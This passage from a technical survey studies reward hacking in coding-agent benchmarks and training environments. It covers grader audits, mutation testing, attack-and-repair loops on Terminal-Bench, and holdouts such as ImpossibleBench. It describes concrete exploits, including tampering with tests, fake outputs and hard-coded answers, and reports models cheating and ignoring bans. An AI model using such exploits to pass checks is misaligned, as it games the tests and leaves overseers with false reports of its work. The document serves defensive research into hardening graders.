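Most of this gap arises because the attacker can exploit a task only if it can write a patch that passes, and such tasks tend to be easier for other models too. In that run, the attacker wrote passing patches, right or wrong, for 32 tasks, including all 28 exploitable ones. Flagging all 32 produces nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. Rajan also drew random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty and the same number that the attacker could pass, and 9% of these sets produced a gap at least as large.

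Combining the three runs gives better evidence that weak tests raise scores. For tasks exploited in at least two runs, random sets of tasks matched the gap only 1.4% of the time. But the attacker exploited 35 of the 39 tasks that it could pass in any run, which leaves only four unexploited tasks for comparison. The large number of submissions doesn't strengthen the evidence much, because they all attempted the same 49 tasks, and a few unusually easy tasks would raise all their scores.

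Checking the audit against leaderboard scores can be misleading, because the audit can seem to get worse when it becomes more accurate. The weaker attacker's original 14 flagged tasks had a gap of 14.1 points, and 123 submissions did better on them. After Rajan removed the three tasks that the attacker had passed only with the correct fix, the gap fell to 7.6 points.

### Repairs that fail

Once an audit has found an exploit, the obvious repair is to add a test that fails on the exploit and passes on the reference fix. Rajan had Sonnet 4 try to write such tests for 11 tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix.

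Six faulty tests from another run contained typical mistakes. One expected a Django function that encodes HTML characters to decode them. Another supplied the same named argument twice, which Python doesn't allow. A test like this can fail every solution, even correct ones, which makes the task impossible and gives GRPO no training signal. A developer who checks only whether the exploit still passes would mistake this for a successful repair.

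Rajan had relied on a model to judge whether each test blocked its exploit. When Rajan later ran the tests, 30 of the 61 checkable positive verdicts were wrong. Discarding tests that fail on the reference fix helped only partly, since 16 of the 42 verdicts made after that step were also wrong. The judge marked seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was. The sample is small, and models from one family did the attacking, test writing and judging. Still, running a test on two patches takes so little compute that there is not much reason to use a model to predict the result.

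A test that handles both patches correctly may still reject other good solutions. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected the tests they had added to SWE-bench Verified and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference fix. They revised or removed these tests before their main evaluation. When Dan and colleagues rewrote instructions, they had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix implement the new version, and they made the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Developers could check new tests in the same way, by running them on independently written solutions.

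Writing tests after seeing what models submit also helps. Yao and colleagues first wrote tests from only the instructions, existing tests and reference solution, and these caught just 13.4% of the wrong attempts that their full audit had found. They then audited up to three passing attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, which caught 72.4% of the wrong attempts at about 15% of the cost. But about half of the attempts that the cheaper method rejected had survived the full audit, often because the instructions were ambiguous. Someone should therefore review a reused test before it is used to set rewards.

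Rajan's paper had to be corrected for these reasons. The first version reported that 28.6% of tasks were exploitable, treated the 14.1-point leaderboard gap as support for the audit, and counted 9 of 11 tasks as repaired. For the second version, Rajan compared the passing patches with the reference fixes and ran the repair tests on the exploits. Each correction made the original pipeline look less successful. An audit warrants particular suspicion when only another model or a correlation confirms one model's success.

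### Damaging correct answers

Attackers look for ways to pass without doing the task, so they can miss a grader that is too lenient. A developer can look for this flaw by damaging a correct answer in a known way and checking whether the grader still accepts it. This adapts mutation testing, in which programmers plant small faults in working code and count how many the tests catch.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, applied mutation testing to KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors. They planted faults in correct programs and kept the 7,384 faults that they could expose with a valid input. The official check missed 16.9% of them. It caught most arithmetic faults but missed 78.6% of precision faults, such as adding up numbers with too few digits.

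One KernelBench problem uses softmax, which converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The list has 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. The grader accepts errors of up to 0.01, about 4,000 times the average share, so a program that returns only zeros passes.

A harsher numerical test can produce false negatives, because two correct programs may round differently. When Du and colleagues reconstructed another team's method for generating extreme inputs, the resulting tests rejected correct programs 107 times. They got better results by choosing inputs based on the faults each one exposed. Two chosen inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. The two inputs caught 94.8% of the faults held back from the selection, which is the fairer estimate.

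Rajan created 780 wrong outputs without a language model by scaling the reference outputs of 40 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks, adding noise to them, shuffling their rows or replacing their values. Five of the 40 graders accepted at least one output that was clearly wrong beyond the task's stated precision. One of these checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optima were missing.

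Rajan fixed four of the five graders. The fifth accepts a susceptibility map with every value multiplied by 1.34, and only someone who knows the field can decide how much error is reasonable. None of the earlier attacks had exploited these five tasks. Such flaws are easy to find when starting from a correct output, but an attacker first has to produce something close to one. A policy may get that close as it improves during training. In the experiment with planted errors, when the grader accepted near misses, the models stopped improving once most answers were close enough to pass.

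The method also works for agents that take actions. *Veritas* (2026) describes tests of the official grader for a benchmark in which agents change a database. The tests used runs that were correct except for a small error, such as a skipped step. The grader caught every such error on 89 tasks but accepted at least one on 33 others. On 24 airline tasks, the correct solution makes no changes to the database, so the grader couldn't distinguish it from doing nothing.

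A grader that catches every planted error can still miss the kinds of errors nobody thought to plant. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a grader that rejected all 28,808 invalid outputs in a stress test. In a separate audit of 1,200 cases, after the team had stopped changing the grader, its verdict differed from the expected one nine times.

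## Terminal-Bench: repairing graders and testing them on stronger attackers

Many of Rajan's repairs failed because the new tests rejected correct solutions, and a model that only read the tests misjudged whether the repairs worked. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair process that runs every new grader on legitimate solutions before accepting it. A small model repairs the graders, and stronger models then attack them. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, in which agents use a command line for tasks such as configuring a server or training a model.

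### How common the exploits are

The team first audited 1,860 tasks from five collections. They told three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to pass each task without doing the work. The models could not see the grader. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, a judge model classified 3,632 as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. The exploits covered 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The team checked 49 of the flagged tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

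The figure of 47 is uncertain, because two earlier papers by overlapping teams report the same 3,632 exploits but fewer tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 331 exploitable tasks, 14 of them in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323, with 13 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the increase. The exploitable share of Terminal-Bench 2.0 is therefore between 15% and 53%, depending on the count.

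An audit for exploits also misses other defects, because it looks for undeserved passes. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found faults in 28 of the same 89 tasks, such as overly specific instructions and outside software that had changed since the release. Repairing the tasks raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, so the original versions had probably been failing good work.

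In about 62% of the exploit traces that Bercovich and colleagues collected, the agent submitted something that passed the tests without any real logic behind it. In 29%, it made up the expected output, and in 12% it replaced or altered a system program. These categories overlap, and one task may allow several of them. In one task, the agent must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attackers passed using empty software packages, a dummy process or a fake version of the program that reports the resolutions, so a repair aimed at one exploit would leave the other two open.

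### Moving the grader out of reach

Older versions of Terminal-Bench had the same flaw as the old SWE-bench Pro grader, which ran in the agent's own container and so relied on programs that the agent could replace.

Patching such exploits one at a time doesn't help for long. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks whole benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine out of ten without solving a task. After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits failed, but new attacks succeeded on most of the benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench. On four benchmarks with better isolation, three rounds of patching brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the grader's code can't make up for a failure to isolate the grader from the agent.

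The boundary is simple to add. Since May 2026, Harbor (2026), the software that runs Terminal-Bench tasks, has let developers grade in a second sandbox. Developers list the files the agent should produce, and Harbor copies only those into the second sandbox. The drawback is that the grader can't inspect anything else, such as a process the agent left running, so it has to start a submitted program itself. According to Terminal-Bench, version 3.0 uses separate containers for all tasks, and its developers also run a "cheating agent" before accepting a task.

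Separate grading also lets developers regrade stored outputs without rerunning the agents, as Terminal-Bench's rules call for when a repair changes only the grader. They could regrade accepted training traces the same way to find any that the repaired grader would reject.

Zeng and colleagues convert tasks to this arrangement automatically. Their software runs the reference solution in a disposable container, records which files it changes, and builds the list from those. The first list is broad and usually includes the agent's whole working folder, so a tampered test or program in that folder would be copied into the clean sandbox along with the real work. Later repairs can therefore change the list.

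### The attack-and-repair loop

On the Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, does both the attacking and the repairing. Each round has four steps:

1. Luna tries up to three times to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the grader's code and the list of copied files but can't edit them. A judge model decides whether a passing attempt is an exploit or an honest solution.
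2. If there is an exploit, Luna proposes a repair to the grader, the agent's environment or the file list. It may not change the task's instruction.
3. The repair must pass three checks. A model reviews it for weakened or hidden tests. The new grader must then accept every saved legitimate solution. Finally, a fresh copy of Luna must solve the task without seeing the grader or the reference solution.
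4. If a check fails, Luna gets the reason and can revise the repair. If all three succeed, the repaired task becomes the target of the next attack.

The loop stops when Luna's attacks fail or after 15 rounds.

One task from the Astropy library shows why the attacks have to continue after each repair. The first exploit replaced the project's tests, which the software had copied along with the agent's code. Luna changed the grader to copy only the file that needed fixing and added tests the agent couldn't change. The next attack disabled a function these tests used to compare results, and the one after that overwrote its replacement. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases or ended the test run early. Each of these attacks depended on the grader as it stood after the previous repair, so a list of attacks on the original grader would not have included most of them.

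The three checks also correct a weakness in the earlier version of the loop. Zhong and colleagues had checked repairs to KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programs, only against the reference solutions. Those solutions never use the standard function for compiling custom code, so the check could not catch repairs that blocked it. The final grader resisted every test attack, but it also rejected every honest solution from two stronger models until the team had a model loosen it. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a fresh solve was the only check, the legitimate success rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2%.

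Checking a repair against saved solutions can also miss problems. In an image classifier task, one of Luna's repairs accepted all 11 saved solutions, but the fresh solution failed because it used a helper file that was no longer on the list. Luna put the file back on the list and kept its new tests, and the repair passed.

### Stronger attackers as the holdout

Luna's failure to find another exploit shows only that the grader resists the attacker it was repaired against. For the final test, Zeng and colleagues used three stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs and started with no record of the earlier attacks: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sol, for example, solves 34.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, compared with 14.3% for Luna.

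This makes the attackers an adversarial holdout, although the tasks are the ones Luna had repaired. Sol is closely related to Luna and may produce similar exploits, so the results for Claude and Gemini are more independent evidence.

Each model made three attempts per task under each of three attack conditions, all with a prompt that told it to cheat. In the first condition, the model got only the task. In the second, it also got descriptions of eight known exploits from public reports, which Luna had not seen. In the third, it got no descriptions but could read the current grader and file list. The models also attempted each task honestly. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on 102 tasks, before and after the whole process.

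| Model | Honest attempts | Attack, task only | Attack, known exploits described | Attack, grader visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% → 92.5% | 43.5% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% → 79.1% | 23.2% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 40.2% |

All three models became much worse at cheating without the grader's code, and the honest success rate changed by about two points at most. With the grader's code, Opus 5 still cheated successfully in nearly two thirds of its attempts.

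Descriptions of known exploits helped Opus 5 before the repairs and seem to have misled it afterwards. Most of these exploits involve tampering with programs the grader uses, which the separate sandbox prevents. When the team ran the loop without a separate sandbox, attacks that used the descriptions still succeeded 82.0% of the time.

The remaining exploits are concentrated in a minority of tasks, which the averages don't show. Given only the task, Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 18 of the 102 repaired tasks (17.6%), and about two thirds of its attempts on those 18 worked. A policy in training could find such exploits quickly, so a developer should either remove these tasks or repair them again and test them with a different attacker.

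A task that survived the attacks isn't necessarily safe either. Across all the collections in the study, Opus 5 originally exploited 295 tasks without seeing the grader. On 201 of them, it no longer succeeded in three attempts, but an exploit that works 20% of the time would fail all three about half the time.

The process worked less well on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated training tasks for agents. Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1% when it saw only the task, and from 98.9% to 74.2% when it could also see the grader. Honest success fell by five percentage points for Opus 5 and eight for Gemini. These results are less encouraging for developers, because large training collections are more likely to resemble SETA than a carefully reviewed benchmark.

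On 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5's attacks on the repaired graders never succeeded when it couldn't see the grader, but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could. The grader has to run the submitted program to measure its speed, so isolation can't fully separate the agent's code from grading. For this benchmark, the team ran the attack-and-repair loop with GPT-5.6 Terra, a somewhat stronger model than Luna. In one task, the loop stopped because Terra found no more exploits. Opus 5 then moved the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't measure it.

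### One repair or many

Zeng and colleagues compared the loop with a one-off repair to find out whether repeated attacks are worth the effort. For the one-off repair, Luna made up to 45 attacks on the separated but unrepaired grader, collected up to 15 exploits, and wrote a single repair against them. The table shows Opus 5's success rate per attempt on the same 102 tasks.

| Grader | Honest attempts | Attack, task only | Attack, grader visible |
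|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One-off repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One-off repair, no checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Loop after 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Loop after 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| Loop after 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Loop without checks, 15 rounds | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

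In their main comparison, Zeng and colleagues report 63.1% for the loop and 72.5% for the one-off repair. But the repairs behind the 72.5% skipped the checks and cut honest success by more than ten points. When both methods use the checks, the loop's 63.1% compares with 83.3% for the one-off repair, a gap of about 20 points.

Part of that gap may come from the loop's higher spending. The loop cost about $1.45 per task in model use and the one-off repair about $0.24, not counting some of the calls to judges and reviewers. Still, the loop was already ahead after two rounds, when Luna had made at most six attacks. This suggests that attacking the repaired grader matters more than collecting many attacks on the original one. On the Astropy task, Opus 5, which could read the grader, beat the one-off version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

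Most of the improvement against attackers without grader access came in the first five rounds. Later rounds mainly helped against attackers who could read the grader, and their success rate was still falling when the loop ended.

Luna's access to the grader was essential. When the team hid the grader's code from Luna, Opus 5's final success rate was 25.8% when it saw only the task and 91.2% when it could also see the grader. A weak attacker with access to the grader evidently finds flaws that a stronger attacker would otherwise find later.

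Without the checks (last row of the table), the loop produced the most resistant graders, but more than a quarter of honest attempts failed. Replaying saved solutions seems to be the most useful single check, since honest success fell to 87.6% without it. Dropping only the fresh solve or only the review didn't lower honest success. The fresh solve clearly helped on the image classifier, but such cases were too rare here to affect the average.

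### What the results leave open

It is unclear whether the 12.1% or the 63.1% better reflects the risk in training. Zhong and colleagues treat access to the grader as a stress test, because an agent in training normally sees only the task and its environment. But training can favour behaviour that passes a test the agent has never seen. Graders can also leak information, like the one in *Avalon-M1* that returned the names of hidden tests. If the tasks are public, the model may also have seen their graders before.

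The choice of tasks probably makes the results look better than they would on a typical training set. The study included only tasks that Luna could solve, 102 in all, and Opus 5 solves them honestly more than 90% of the time, so a policy that strong would gain little by cheating. A policy gains most from exploits on tasks it rarely solves, and the study provides little evidence about those. The checks would also be harder to run on such tasks, because the developer would have few saved solutions and a fresh attempt would usually fail just because the task is hard.

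"Honest success" is a rough measure because it counts every rewarded attempt, whether or not the solution was correct. A stricter grader that caught more mistakes would appear to reject legitimate work. A grader that started rejecting some good solutions and accepting some bad ones could appear unchanged.

The attack rates also depend on a judge, Sol, which decided which rewarded attacks were exploits, including its own. The hand check in the first audit looked for honest solutions that the judge had labelled as exploits, not for exploits it had missed. Bercovich and colleagues measured such misses by having GPT-5.4 look for exploits in recorded traces. With false alarms on 5% of honest traces, it caught 82% of exploits when it could read the attacker's reasoning, but only 44% when it could see just the actions and their results. If the exploits that remain after repairs mostly look like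 honest work, a judge may miss a larger share of them, and part of the measured fall in attack success would come from those misses.

The judge is unlikely to explain the whole fall, though. In the earlier study, Zhong and colleagues used no judge and counted every rewarded attack as a success, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate still fell from 39.2% to 16.7%.

Repairing the grader can't fix every task. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task that requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no grader there can distinguish the two. The developer should move such a task to a different environment or leave it out.

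The largest gap is that nobody trained a model on the repaired graders, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work. Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker from the same generation as the policy should find much the same exploits. That is plausible at the start of training but less certain after thousands of updates, and this uncertainty would be a reason to repeat the attacks with checkpoints of the policy.

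Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training environments open to cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The company flagged more than 10% of its production environments during a freeze that began in April 2026 and readmitted them only after repairs. Researchers could test directly whether repairing graders reduces cheating by training one copy of a model with the original graders and another with the repaired ones, then comparing how often each cheats according to a grader that neither used in training.

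## Holdout tasks in which cheating can be recognised for certain

The attack rates for the repaired Terminal-Bench graders depended on a judge model, which may have misclassified some exploits as honest work. Developers can rely less on judges by building holdout tasks in which cheating leaves evidence that a simple program can check. Most of these tasks measure how readily a model cheats and reveal much less about flaws in the training graders, so developers still have to attack those graders separately.

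### Tests that contradict the instruction

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks so that no solution should be able to both follow the instructions and pass. Any pass then counts as a cheat. In the "one-off" version, a language model changes the expected result of one test. For example, a function has to count certain integers and the right count is 2, but the altered test expects 3. In the "conflicting" version, the model keeps the correct test and adds a copy that expects a different result.

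The team made both versions of 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the reference fix and an empty patch, and dropped any altered test that either of them passed. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The team instructed them to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

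GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some models edited the tests. Others created an object that compares as equal to any text, or made a function track how many times it had been called so that it could return a different answer the second time.

These rates depend heavily on the setup. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a looser prompt and 1% with the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, its rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a faulty task and quit. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, so the high rates don't apply to training environments that hide their tests well.

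Passing a conflicting task also proves cheating only if the requirements really contradict each other. In one such task, from Astropy, one test requires an error message to contain "random_attr", and the added test requires the same message to contain "prop". A message that names both the missing attribute and the property that needed it would pass both tests and would arguably be a good fix. Someone should therefore check that the instruction really rules out what the altered test requires.

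### Planted exploits that trigger an alarm

Most real tasks are possible, so a developer also needs to know whether a model cheats when it could do the work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship, with planted exploits and software that records when the agent uses them. The agent has access to a simulated file system. Depending on the game, the files may include the answer, source code with a useful bug, or the opponent's instructions, which the agent can read or add to.

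The 12 models' average cheating rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but rates varied greatly with the type of exploit. GPT-5.4 never opened the answer file, yet it used a planted bug in 28% of its trajectories. GLM-5.1 opened the answer file in 10% and read the opponent's instructions in 60%. Finding that a model avoids one planted exploit is therefore weak evidence that it avoids others.

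*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. A script copies each task's reference solution and tests into a folder named `admin` in the agent's container, and file watchers record every read or write. Five agents attempted all the tasks under five conditions, at a total cost of about $2,500. The table shows how often they opened or changed the planted files.

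| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended exploits | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

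The team regards the general warning in the second condition as the most realistic, because a developer can't name an exploit that nobody has found yet. The warning roughly halved the rate for four models, but Gemini's rose. A precise ban doesn't always work either. In one run, GLM-5.2 had already run the scripts in `admin` and reasoned that the instruction only forbade reading them.

The watchers prove that an agent opened a file, but not that it meant to cheat. The folder's README explains what the files are for and doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Runs in which the agent ignored an explicit ban or copied the solution are better evidence of cheating. The measured rates can also be too low, because the watchers miss every exploit outside the planted folder.

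### Hidden tests, judges and edited files

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The agent got most of the tests in a file it could edit, while the team held back a random 30%, up to ten per problem. A program that has memorised the visible answers should fail the hidden tests. The team also flagged any change to the test files and had judge models read the submitted code. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

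Coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced fourteen submissions that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven of these were cheats and three were shortcuts that work only for some inputs, but the other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

Passing the hidden tests didn't prove that a solution was legitimate either. Three of Claude's shortcuts passed all of them, because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. Even with varied tests, a shortcut that fails on 5% of inputs would pass ten random tests about 60% of the time.

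Flagging edits to the test files produced another kind of false alarm, because Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after solving the problem correctly, apparently to tidy up.

The judges seemed to do best. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. But the data included only 12 examples of cheating, and people checked only some of the submissions that no detector had flagged, so an exploit that every detector missed could count as honest.

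An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so these tasks provide known cheats for testing a judge. Zhong and colleagues showed two Claude models traces that had passed impossible tasks. The models detected 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one cheat they missed, the agent had been asked to replace some outdated option names in Django. It kept giving priority to an old name, as the altered test required, and called this backward compatibility. Developers can test a judge in the same way before relying on it to detect cheating in training.

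EvilGenie also shows that bad tests can lead to cheating. Nine of its problems have tests that reject valid answers or contain errors. OpenAI's agent hard-coded answers on four of these, but on only one of the other 145. The sample is small, but the result gives developers another reason to look for tests that reject valid answers, since cheating may be the only way to earn the reward on those tasks.

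### Shortcuts in longer tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses longer tasks, such as analysing logs and speeding up a program. They contain shortcuts like those in ordinary benchmarks, such as grading scripts and metadata that the agent can reach. Fixed rules search the record of commands and file accesses for six kinds of exploit. In one task, the agent must extract certain identifiers from a large log. OpenAI's o3 found the finished list in a metadata file and copied it.

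Of the 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits. The highest exploit rates were 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 has the same base model as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, and its rate was 0.6%. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, although the two models' training differed in other ways.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains in which each step needs the output of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, somewhat more common in chains of three or four, and much more common in chains of five. Thaman attributes the sharp rise to the fifth step being the first one graded on hidden data, so the agent can't check its own work. But the evidence for a jump at exactly five steps is thin. Each model attempted five chains of each length, making 65 per length across all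 models, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five is only about five chains.

All 13 models also cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, including the two with clean records, whose cheating rates reached 1.8% and 1.2%. The studies with planted exploits also found more cheating on harder tasks, but *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks. These results are compatible. Difficulty makes a shortcut more attractive when a task is solvable, but honest work never passes an impossible task, so difficulty there mainly makes it harder to work out how to cheat. A holdout of solvable tasks should therefore include some as hard as the hardest in training.

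Thaman changed the environment by restricting file access, tightening the grading, verifying intermediate steps and randomising some outputs. For the same models, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). An exploit rate therefore depends on both the model and its environment.

### A model's tendency and a grader's weakness

| Holdout | Evidence of cheating | What it mainly measures |
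|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | The agent passes | Whether the model puts tests above instructions |
| Hack-verifiable environments | The agent uses a planted file or bug | Whether the model takes an available shortcut |
| EvilGenie's hidden tests | The program passes visible tests but fails hidden ones | The model's shortcuts and gaps in the visible tests |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | The agent's actions match a rule for exploits | How often the model uses shortcuts the environment leaves open |
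| Attacks on training graders | A wrong solution earns the reward | The grader's weakness |

Even a model's tendency to cheat depends on the benchmark. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on *ImpossibleBench* and EvilGenie. The models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in the first but at most 2% in the second. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted files and least often on *ImpossibleBench*.

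A readiness gate needs to measure both the model and the grader, because cheating is rewarded only when the model tries an exploit and the grader accepts it. If a model tries to cheat in 20% of attempts and the grader accepts a quarter of those, cheating is rewarded in 5% of all attempts. A weak grader can be a risk even when the model rarely cheats, because training can make a successful exploit more common.

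Before training, then, the grader's weakness is more urgent than the model's tendency to cheat. The developer can measure that tendency on impossible tasks, using the starting model as a baseline, and repeat the measurement on checkpoints. If a checkpoint cheats more than the starting model did, training may be rewarding an exploit that the attacks on the grader missed.

These tasks should stay out of training. A model that passed an impossible task would earn reward for cheating, while a penalty for opening `admin` might teach it only to avoid folders with that name. Planted exploits can also be much easier to use than natural ones. Cursor's Composer recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, which takes far more skill than opening a labelled folder, so a planted file tests whether a model will take an easy shortcut but not whether it can find an obscure one.

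### What zero exploits can prove

Suppose an attacker tries 100 independent tasks and finds no exploit. If the true exploit rate is p, the chance of finding none in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If no exploits are found in 100 tasks, the report can claim an exploit rate below 3%, or below 0.3% if none are found in 1,000. A single exploit in 100 tasks would raise the bound to about 4.7%.

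Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such results to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how many patients they studied. For a grader, the bound applies only to the attacker tested, with the same access and number of attempts, on tasks like those in the sample.

The detector needs checking too. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits. By the 3/n rule, up to 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one, which is higher than the exploit rate reported for eight of the 13 models.

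The tasks also have to be independent. Three attempts at each of 100 tasks don't count as 300 tasks, and neither do 300 variants of one template, because a single flaw may affect them all. Thaman gives an upper bound of 1.3% on the exploit rate for the two models with no exploits, using a formula slightly more cautious than the 3/n rule. That figure fits about 275 observations, which is the total if the six steps in each of 40 task instances are counted separately and 35 chains are added. If the steps within an instance aren't independent, the bound is too low. Counting only the 75 instances and chains would raise it to about 4.8%.

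A bound of 3% is also loose for training, since it would allow up to 900 rewarded exploits in a run of 30,000 attempts. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, only 1.2% of the traces were cheats before cheating spread. Ruling out that rate takes about 250 clean tasks.

### Why a holdout wears out

The 3/n bound assumes that nobody has adjusted the grader to the holdout. Suppose a grader accepts 12 of 100 held-out exploits, and an engineer reads the 12, blocks each one and runs the holdout again. The grader now accepts none. If each repair blocks only the exact exploit it was written for, the grader would still accept about 12 of 100 fresh exploits, so the zero does not support "below 3%".

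In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the analyst never trains on the holdout. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No model can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. Their simulated analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The model scored over 63% on the holdout but about 50% on fresh data.

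Each check had revealed a little about the holdout's chance patterns, and the analyst had built hundreds of these patterns into the model. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a dataset can support grows exponentially with its size if the analyst chooses them all in advance, but only linearly if each question depends on earlier answers.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm named Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns:

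1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm computes its score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the scores are close, within about four percentage points in the experiment, the algorithm returns only the training score. The analyst learns nothing more than that the two agree.
3. If the scores are further apart, the algorithm returns the holdout score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold.
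4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

In the simulation, this prevented overfitting, and the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. Researchers can check a very large number of questions against the holdout this way, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

The method is hard to apply to an exploit holdout, which may contain only a few hundred cases. The formula in the proof requires about 14 million cases to keep 100 successive answers within ten percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues warn that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own simulation. But with 100 cases, chance alone can shift a score by several points, so a four-point threshold would be of little use.

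The guarantee also assumes that the cases are a random sample from a fixed population, but attackers change their methods when a grader changes. Thresholdout returns only an average, and an engineer has to see the exploit to repair a flaw.

Reusing held-out data doesn't always do much damage. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* notes that researchers disagree about whether machine learning competitions generally overfit theirs. The risk of overfitting is greater with held-out exploits, because engineers read individual cases and write fixes for them.

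A developer can still reveal as little as possible about the holdout. Someone other than the grader's engineers should keep it and report only totals. Once an engineer has read an exploit, it should move to the repair set and a new one should replace it in the holdout. The developer should also keep one batch unopened for the final decision, ideally from an attacker that took no part in the repairs. If the grader fails on that batch, the developer needs a fresh one for the next decision.

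## Predicting which flaws training will find, and when

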